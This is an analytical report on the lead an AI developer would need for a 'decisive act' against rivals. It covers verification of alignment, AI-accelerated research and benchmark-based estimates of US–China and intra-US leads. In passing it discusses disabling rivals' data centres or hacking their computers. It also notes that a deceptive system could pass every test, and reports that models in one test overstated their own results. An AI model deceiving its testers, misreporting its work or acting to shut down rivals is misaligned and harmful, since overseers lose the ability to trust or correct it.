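Alignment research is probably the least provocative preparation, since rivals can use the results to make their own systems safer. Inspection agreements would also be useful in a pivotal process, even if nobody attempted a decisive act.

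### Where the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, which is a reason to use the Manhattan Project's other method and pursue several at once. But managers can choose among solutions, or combine them as the project's leaders did, only if they can tell which ones work. Measurements at Los Alamos showed that the plutonium gun would fail, whereas a failed approach to alignment might produce a system that behaves perfectly in every test.

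Suppose each approach has a 40% chance of producing a safe system. Safe systems always pass the developer's tests, but some unsafe ones pass too, and the developer picks at random among the systems that pass.

| Share of unsafe systems that pass | Approaches | Developer relies on a safe system | Developer relies on an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| One in two | 3 | 56% | 42% |
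| One in 20 | 1 | 40% | 3% |
| One in 20 | 3 | 76% | 6% |

With the weak test, two extra approaches raise the chance of success by 16 percentage points and the chance of relying on an unsafe system by 12 points. A failed uranium plant would have wasted money, but an unsafe system that nobody recognises as unsafe could cause a catastrophe. Better tests may therefore be worth more than extra approaches.

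The table also assumes that the approaches fail independently. Several approaches might share a flaw because they train the same kind of model, rely on the same theory of how it learns, or use the same AI to do the research. If the tests rest on the same mistake, every system could pass them and still be unsafe.

A developer planning an irreversible act would also be unable to run a full trial like the 1945 plutonium test. Missile defence faces a similar difficulty. Chaplain explained that flight tests cannot completely assess the whole system because of its size, its complexity and safety concerns, so the Missile Defense Agency relies heavily on computer models, which need data from real tests. GAO reported that by 2012 the agency had collected only 15% of the critical data it needed and did not expect to have the rest until between 2017 and 2022. A developer with a lead of a year or two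 could not wait that long for an alternative to a full trial.

Smaller trials can restore some of the method's value. The missile agency ran more than 50 tests of components and subcomponents while redesigning its failed interceptor. A developer could likewise test the AI system and the machines separately, although this might miss faults that appear only when the two operate together.

The developer might also carry out the act in stages, starting with reversible steps. If the act began by switching off data centres without damaging them, their owners could restart them after a mistake. The people in charge could then reasonably accept weaker evidence for the first step than for a permanent one. But a deceptive system might behave well until the last stage, and the first stage would warn rivals of the later ones. Pausing three times to check the results, for a month each time, would also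 add three months to the required lead.

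## Allowing for AI that speeds up the work

The 33-month overlapped schedule mostly assumes that work goes at something like today's pace. On day zero a developer would have much more capable AI than today's, and could do parts of the schedule far faster. An analyst can allow for this with Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors help a computer only with the part of a program they can share. The same reasoning gives

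new time = old time × (fixed share + fast share / speed-up factor).

The fast share is the part of the old time that AI can speed up, the fixed share is the rest, and the speed-up factor is how many times faster the first part goes. In the five-task network, aligning and verifying the system took nine months. If AI does 70% of that work ten times as fast, the two stages take

9 × (0.3 + 0.7 / 10) = 3.3 months.

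Infinitely fast AI would still leave 2.7 months. The table gives the new time in months for other assumptions.

| Fast share | Twice as fast | 10 times | 50 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If AI speeds up 70% of the work, increasing the speedup from 10 times to 50 times saves only half a month. Keeping the speedup at 10 times but raising that share to 90% saves more than a month and a half. Once AI is fast, then, an analyst learns more by studying how much of the work it speeds up than by refining the estimate of the speedup.

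One way to estimate the share is to list the tasks and judge each one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* does this for AI research in general, rating more than 60 tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. An analyst would need a similar list for alignment and verification, with the number of days each task takes.

The work that remains slow consists of training runs, tests that must run for a set time, construction, and decisions that people insist on making themselves. A six-week training run, a month-long test and a week of deliberation would take up nearly all of the 2.7 months.

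### What happens to the whole schedule

If AI sped up only alignment and verification, the project would still take 33 months, because everyone would be waiting for the factories.

Suppose instead that AI does 70% of the work in alignment and verification ten times as fast. Suppose it also does 20% of the work in the later and physical stages ten times as fast, mainly design, planning and paperwork. These shares are assumptions, and the times before the speedup are the middle values.

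| | Old time | New time |
|---|---|---|
| Align and verify | 18 months | 6.7 months |
| Build, with existing factories | 20 months | 16.4 months |
| Carry out and enforce | 13 months | 10.7 months |
| **Required lead** | **33 months** | **27 months** |
| **Required lead if building is finished before day zero** | **31 months** | **17 months** |

AI that speeds up research saves six months if the factories still have to be built and about 14 months if they are ready. A developer that expects its AI to do this therefore has more reason to build the factories early.

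The speedup factor has to be relative to the pace of work that the old time assumes. The low values for alignment already assume that AI does most of the remaining engineering, so applying Amdahl's law to them would count that help twice. Developers in 2026 also use AI for much of their work, so a duration taken from their recent projects already includes that help.

### How much AI speeds up research now

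The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

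Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public measurement is an index of benchmark scores. It has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but at only 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 figure exaggerates the acceleration.

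The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in response to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In the group's most aggressive model forecast less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4%.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, though AI is automating some components. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement,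 in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

Both statements could be true. AI might contribute to many improvements while people and experiments still set the overall pace, or Google might have sped up after it wrote the report. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't include a number, so the October finding is more useful for a schedule.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI doing research also contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

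Direct tests of AI as a researcher have gone less well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

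*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test, in which agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both answers.

Anthropic could still get a large speed-up despite these failures, because experienced people there can choose the questions and leave the engineering to AI. The failures matter more for alignment, where choosing the question and recognising a good answer may be most of the work.

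Agents can do a large technical project quickly when an exact checker is available. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, had written in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, so the agents had to translate a known argument into a language in which a computer could check every step.

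Writing a machine-checked proof is nearly ideal work for AI. The agents could divide the proof into many small pieces and work on them at the same time. The checker quickly rejected any piece that was wrong, so a bad idea wasted little time. Nobody had to trust the agents, since a proof that passes the checker is valid regardless of who wrote it or why. People still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what the theorem says, but that is a small job compared with reading the whole proof.

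No such checker exists for the claim that an AI system is safe, but a developer could use a checker for parts of the job, such as proving that monitoring software meets its specification. Writing the right specification would still be slow.

### Faster researchers and faster research

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that Anthropic's researchers would have to be working about ten times as fast to produce the acceleration that METR reports.

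In her calculation, a model's ability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace of progress to double.

Finding better algorithms in turn requires both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

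speed-up of algorithmic research = √(speed-up of labour).

Labour would therefore have to go four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, a figure she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

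For a tenfold speed-up of labour, her square-root rule and Amdahl's law (with a fast share of 70%) give similar answers, 3.2 times and 2.7 times. But for a hundredfold speed-up, they give 10 times and 3.3 times. They differ because the square-root rule assumes researchers can make up for scarce experiments by thinking harder, for instance by designing one good experiment instead of running ten poor ones, while Amdahl's law assumes the slow tasks still have to be done.

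Each rule suits a different part of the schedule. The square-root rule seems plausible for finding better algorithms. Verification is closer to Amdahl's assumption, because some tests have to run for months.

### Several years of progress in one

If AI can do the research itself, progress might keep accelerating. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves the algorithms, which lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, and those researchers then improve the algorithms even faster.

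Whether this happens depends on how much progress extra research produces. Suppose that each time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Software efficiency has recently more than tripled each year, so five doublings are roughly three years of progress at that rate. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 2, each later doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and all five take 11 months. If *r* is 1, they take 20 months. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows and there is no explosion.

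Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built a model that includes both this loop and the limits that eventually stop it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, but could fit in as many as ten. Three years of progress would let chips that run 10 million digital workers run about 270 million, and each worker would be more capable.

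The first objection is that *r* may be too low. Estimates based on past human research allow for values both below and above one. The second is that AI researchers would still have to wait for computers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, note that training a system from scratch takes months and that improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. They argue that workarounds could still permit a runaway loop. For example, a developer might improve an existing model instead of training a new one, but it would have to show that this works equally well.

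Nobody knows how far software can improve, either. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper on the model, draws on interviews about how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. The co-author who did the interviews conceded in the comments that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed. Wider uncertainty would increase the chance of a far larger explosion, so this objection is not a reason for caution about the model's headline figure.

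The model also starts only when AI can do the work of top researchers with little direction. The failed tests suggest that AI could not yet do this in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues expect that it will be able to in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no visible bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Economists more often expect the main feedback loops to run through chip production and robots, over five to 20 years.

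For a schedule, it seems reasonable to use three years of progress in one calendar year as a middle case, and to try one year and ten years as well. These are rates of progress in AI software, so they don't measure how much faster anyone could verify a system or build a factory.

### A fixed lead and a growing gap in ability

The capability gap, unlike the lead, is how far apart two developers' systems are on a given day. An analyst can measure it in months of progress at the old pace. If the leader works at ten times the old pace throughout a four-month lead, it is

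4 × 10 = 40 months

of old-pace progress ahead.

Suppose the follower goes through the same steps as the leader, four months later. Both speed up as their AI gets better, until software reaches its limits and the pace drops back. The table gives each developer's pace over the preceding four months, as a multiple of the pace before the speed-up.

| Month | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lead | Capability gap |
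|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 months | 20 months |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 16 | 10 | 10 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 4 months | 4 months |

The follower is never more than four months behind, but around months 12 to 16 the leader's system is vastly better. Bostrom's example of a project that wins outright with a six-month lead relies on this effect. The advantage is temporary, because four months after the leader reaches the limits, the follower has almost completely caught up.

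A large gap in ability helps if the leader can turn it into a faster act. A much stronger system might find a way to stop rivals using only software or far fewer machines. It might also be better at finding hidden projects and at defending itself against a weaker system. This assumes that the stronger system is safe to use, but a developer that aligned the system it had in month 4 may have to start again with the one it has in month 12.

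If the leader stops improving its system to work on safety, the gap starts closing. Suppose that it stops in month 16. The follower, working at ten times the old pace, makes up all 40 months in the next four. The leader gets much less from the same period, since only part of its work has sped up. If 70% of alignment and verification goes ten times as fast, four months are enough for

4 / 0.37 = 10.8 months

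of work at the old pace. That would cover the nine months in the five-task network, but not the 18 months in the middle case.

AI speeds up physical stages even less. Forethought notes that a developer can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, whereas producing millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. If a factory takes 16 months to build, a developer with a four-month lead will not finish it in time, however large the gap in ability becomes.

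Faster research can even shorten the lead itself. The follower in the table speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader did. If it can buy access to the leader's AI, or to another company's equally good model, it will speed up sooner. The lead is then

lead = capability gap / follower's pace.

A follower that would need eight months to catch up at the old pace needs only four if it works twice as fast. An analyst who measured the lead before AI sped up research would therefore estimate it at twice its real length. With the shorter lead, the 16-month factory would be 12 months too slow instead of eight.

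## Measuring the lead of US over Chinese developers

An observed lead is an analyst's estimate based on real models and developers. Every model to lead Epoch AI's main index since 2023 has been American, and the strongest competitors from other countries have been Chinese. Testers report the gap between the two countries in points or percentages, so an analyst has to convert it into months before comparing it with the required lead.

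### From scores to months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scores 157.33. One way to measure its lag is to look up when an American model first scored at least as high. GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. The other way is to divide the score gap by the yearly trend. The best American model when K3 came out was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48, so

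lag = (162.48 − 157.33) / 14 × 12 = 4.4 months.

The two methods agree for K3, but they can differ a lot. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind, but at 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months.

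Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can qualify even when it is probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

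Release dates can explain the rest. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the data Epoch used, above GPT-5 but not above Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. By strict matching, K2.6 was therefore 5.1 months behind on 22 April 2026. The leading model was 6.1 points ahead that day, or 5.3 months at the trend rate. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap rose to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months. The matched lag hardly changed, because it depends on when American models passed K2.6's score, not on how much they have improved since.

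### How long past leads lasted

Both methods measure back from the follower's latest model. The definition of a lead suggests starting from the leader's model instead and measuring how long the follower takes to match it. The table does this for every American model that set a record between September 2024 and February 2026, using Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score as high | Released | Lead in months |
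|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 6.0 |
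| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 5.3 |

The leads in the table average 6.5 months. A small change in score could change an individual lead considerably, because some Chinese models barely passed the American score. If Qwen3.7-Max had scored half a point lower, Gemini 3 Pro's lead would have lasted 7.9 months, until Kimi K3. The table also leaves out leads that had not ended by mid-August, when the data end. No Chinese model in the data had matched GPT-5.4 Pro or its successors by then.

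Epoch AI's own comparison gives a similar average lag of seven months for Chinese models from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, Epoch AI calculated how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four months to 14 months, peaking in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

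If Chinese models have not yet matched a US model, measuring the US lead requires forecasting when they will. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) extended the trend for Chinese models to the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It forecast that they would reach that level in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forecast lag was probably somewhat too long, because the post used a provisional score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points below the one Epoch later gave that model.

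### How the US government's testers measure ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation centre, runs its own tests. It combines them with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 73% chance of solving a task one unit easier. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' results. Because this accounts for task difficulty, CAISI can compare models that took different sets of tests.

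CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI 2026) gave the Chinese model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

To estimate the gap in months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed similarly to GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Both findings could be true, given CAISI's results on individual tests.

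| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench: translating software into another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024: school competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

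V4 Pro is close behind on the last three, which are well-known public tests, and far behind on the others. PortBench is unpublished, and CAISI used a version of the puzzles that few people have seen.

Epoch's scores support CAISI's figure for this model. V4 Pro scores 149.2 points, just below GPT-5, which was released eight and a half months earlier. But Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, nearly two points higher, which cuts China's lag at that time to only five months. CAISI considered V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had evaluated, so part of the two organisations' disagreement is about which Chinese model was in front.

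### Different lags for the same model

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and claimed that the model's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) instead found the model similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb matched it to GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag varies widely depending on which matching model's release date is used.

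| Measure | American equivalent | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's index | Just below Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

The best measure of the lead for a decisive act is the one closest to what the act requires. If the act depends on breaking into rivals' computers, tests of cyber capability are more informative than an overall score.

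The best evidence on Kimi K3's cyber ability is a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the top models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

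The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the top American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The two institutes did not give the lag in months. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, so K3 was probably at least three months behind on that test. K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than other models' ratings. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

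### Why a percentage is not a time

Some widely quoted figures give the lead as a difference in score rather than in time. Stanford University has put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. This may be Stanford's figure, rounded.

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on where the scale starts. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index is 3.2% below Claude Fable 5's. Subtracting 100 points from every score would increase the gap to 8.2% without any change in the models.

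The time that a percentage gap represents also depends on how fast scores are rising. When the best models scored about 126 and gained 6 points a year, a 3% gap represented seven and a half months of progress. At 162 points and 14 points a year, the same percentage represents about four months. Comparing a 2.7% gap with a required lead therefore requires knowing both the scale and the pace of progress.

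### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the figures from late 2026

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and press reports about it conflict. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it took 93 days to match an American model. The article does not name the American model, so readers cannot check the figure. The article also mentions an index that launched only in late October.

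EconoTimes also gives K3.1 Pro a score of 46 or 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis' page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a score of 55. 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the firm expected the model to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Both EconoTimes' figures and the firm's imply that the leader scored about 58. EconoTimes may therefore have given the new model the previous open-weight leader's score, though a later revision of the index could also explain the difference.

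Even the correct score doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro has nearly caught up. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. But Astra shared first place on Epoch's index that month. scaling01 explains that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and regards the index as a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

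Individual tests vary even more. On a test of difficult engineering decisions in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7% and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 50.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, although it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 near the top of Epoch's index.

The American frontier has also advanced. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, more than the earlier trend predicted. If K3.1 Pro improved on K3 at Moonshot's usual pace of about 14 points a year, it would score about 161. Measured by when a US model reached the same score, it would be six months behind, because GPT-5.5 Pro passed that level in April. Measured by the score gap, it would be 13 points, or 11 months, behind Fable 5.2.

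Those figures describe different leads. The Chinese developers took six months to reach a level that American models had already passed. They are forecast to need eleven months to reach the current record at their usual pace, though they could get there sooner if AI speeds up their research too.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a gap of up to nine months, citing chip controls and measures against copying American models. This is a prediction, so estimates should not treat it as a measured lag.

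### Objections to the measurements

The most serious objection is that developers can train their models on material that resembles the public tests. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. If so, an index built mainly from public tests understates the American lead.

CAISI's use of unpublished tests is a good answer to this, and it committed to the full set of tests before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public test, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. But outsiders can't check an unpublished test, and CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments. Its finding would be more convincing if a tester in a third country found the same lag with different private tests.

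The choice of tests affects the measured lead even when nobody has trained for them. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agent tasks among the 35, and none of cybersecurity or biology. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that people preferred K3's web-page code to every other model's. But K3 scored about 39% on the hardest section of a mathematics test, while some American models scored close to 90%.

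Combining many tests reduces the effect of any one choice, but it also hides differences like these. Item response theory assumes one number can describe a model's ability. A developer could be nine months ahead in mathematics and level in web design, and an average would misstate its lead in both.

Release dates are another source of error, because developers release models weeks or months apart and a Chinese model rarely matches a US model exactly in capability. Kimi K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so its lag is 5.3 months counted from the first or 4.4 months counted from the second. scaling01 avoided this choice by fitting a trend line to each country's models, and found a lag of 6.1 months. But a trend line smooths over real jumps, so 6.1 months is too long if K3 was a breakthrough.

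Measuring the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out also understates how far behind China usually is, because the lag then grows by a day each day until the next Chinese advance. If no other Chinese model had beaten K3 before K3.1 Pro appeared, the matched lag would have grown from 4.4 months to 7.6. Epoch's daily averages avoid this problem. Neither method can account for models that developers have finished but not released.

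### A range for mid-2026

For models released to the public between April and July 2026, a defensible estimate of the American lead is four to eight months, with six as the middle value. The low end is Kimi K3's lag at release, and the high end is CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six months is close to both the average of the ten completed leads and CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2.

The range is less reliable for December 2026, after Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2. For the lead at Fable 5.2's level, an estimate of 11 months is also worth trying, but it depends on an assumed score for K3.1 Pro and on Chinese developers keeping to their earlier pace.

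## Measuring leads among US developers and what changes a lead

A leader has to complete a decisive act before its nearest rival catches up, and for a leading American company that rival is usually another American company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Having several rivals also brings the deadline forward. Suppose three rivals are each either three or nine months behind, independently and with equal odds. Each is six months behind on average, but the nearest is nine months behind only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The expected lead is therefore

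3 × 7/8 + 9 × 1/8 = 3.75 months.

### How far each American developer trails

The table gives lags in months on Epoch AI's index. The smallest and largest lags cover April 2024 to February 2026 and compare each developer with a straight line through the leading scores, so a negative lag means a model scored above the line. The last two columns are for 13 August 2026, when Epoch's data end. "By score" converts the score gap to Claude Fable 5 into months at the trend rate, and "by date" counts the months since another developer first scored as high.

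| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag | Best model in August 2026 | By score | By date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | −1.6 | 5.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 | 7.2 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 | Grok 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

A large lag can shrink in a single day, so a leader that stops watching a developer far behind it could suddenly face a serious competitor. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model was a year old and scored below one that OpenAI had released almost 19 months before. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which cut its lag to less than five months.

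The nearest rival in August was American, and the next nearest was Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.2 points higher than Google's best model, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly higher than xAI's and Meta's. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI and Meta were roughly level.

An analyst can measure leads directly by finding, for each record-setting model, the first model from another developer of any nationality that scored as high.

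| Record-setting model | Released | First rival to score as high | Released | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.5 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 3.4 |
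| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 1.5 |

The average lead is 3.2 months. For the ten models that also appear in the comparison with China, it is 3.4 months, about half the 6.5 months that Chinese developers took to match them. Some of the longer leads depend on tiny differences in score. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.15 points less than o3. If it had matched o3's score, o3's lead would have been 2.8 months instead of 7.1.

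First place changed hands five times between March 2025 and June 2026. It went from OpenAI to Google and back twice, then to Anthropic. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic regained it in November with Claude Fable 5.2, the seventh change in about 20 months.

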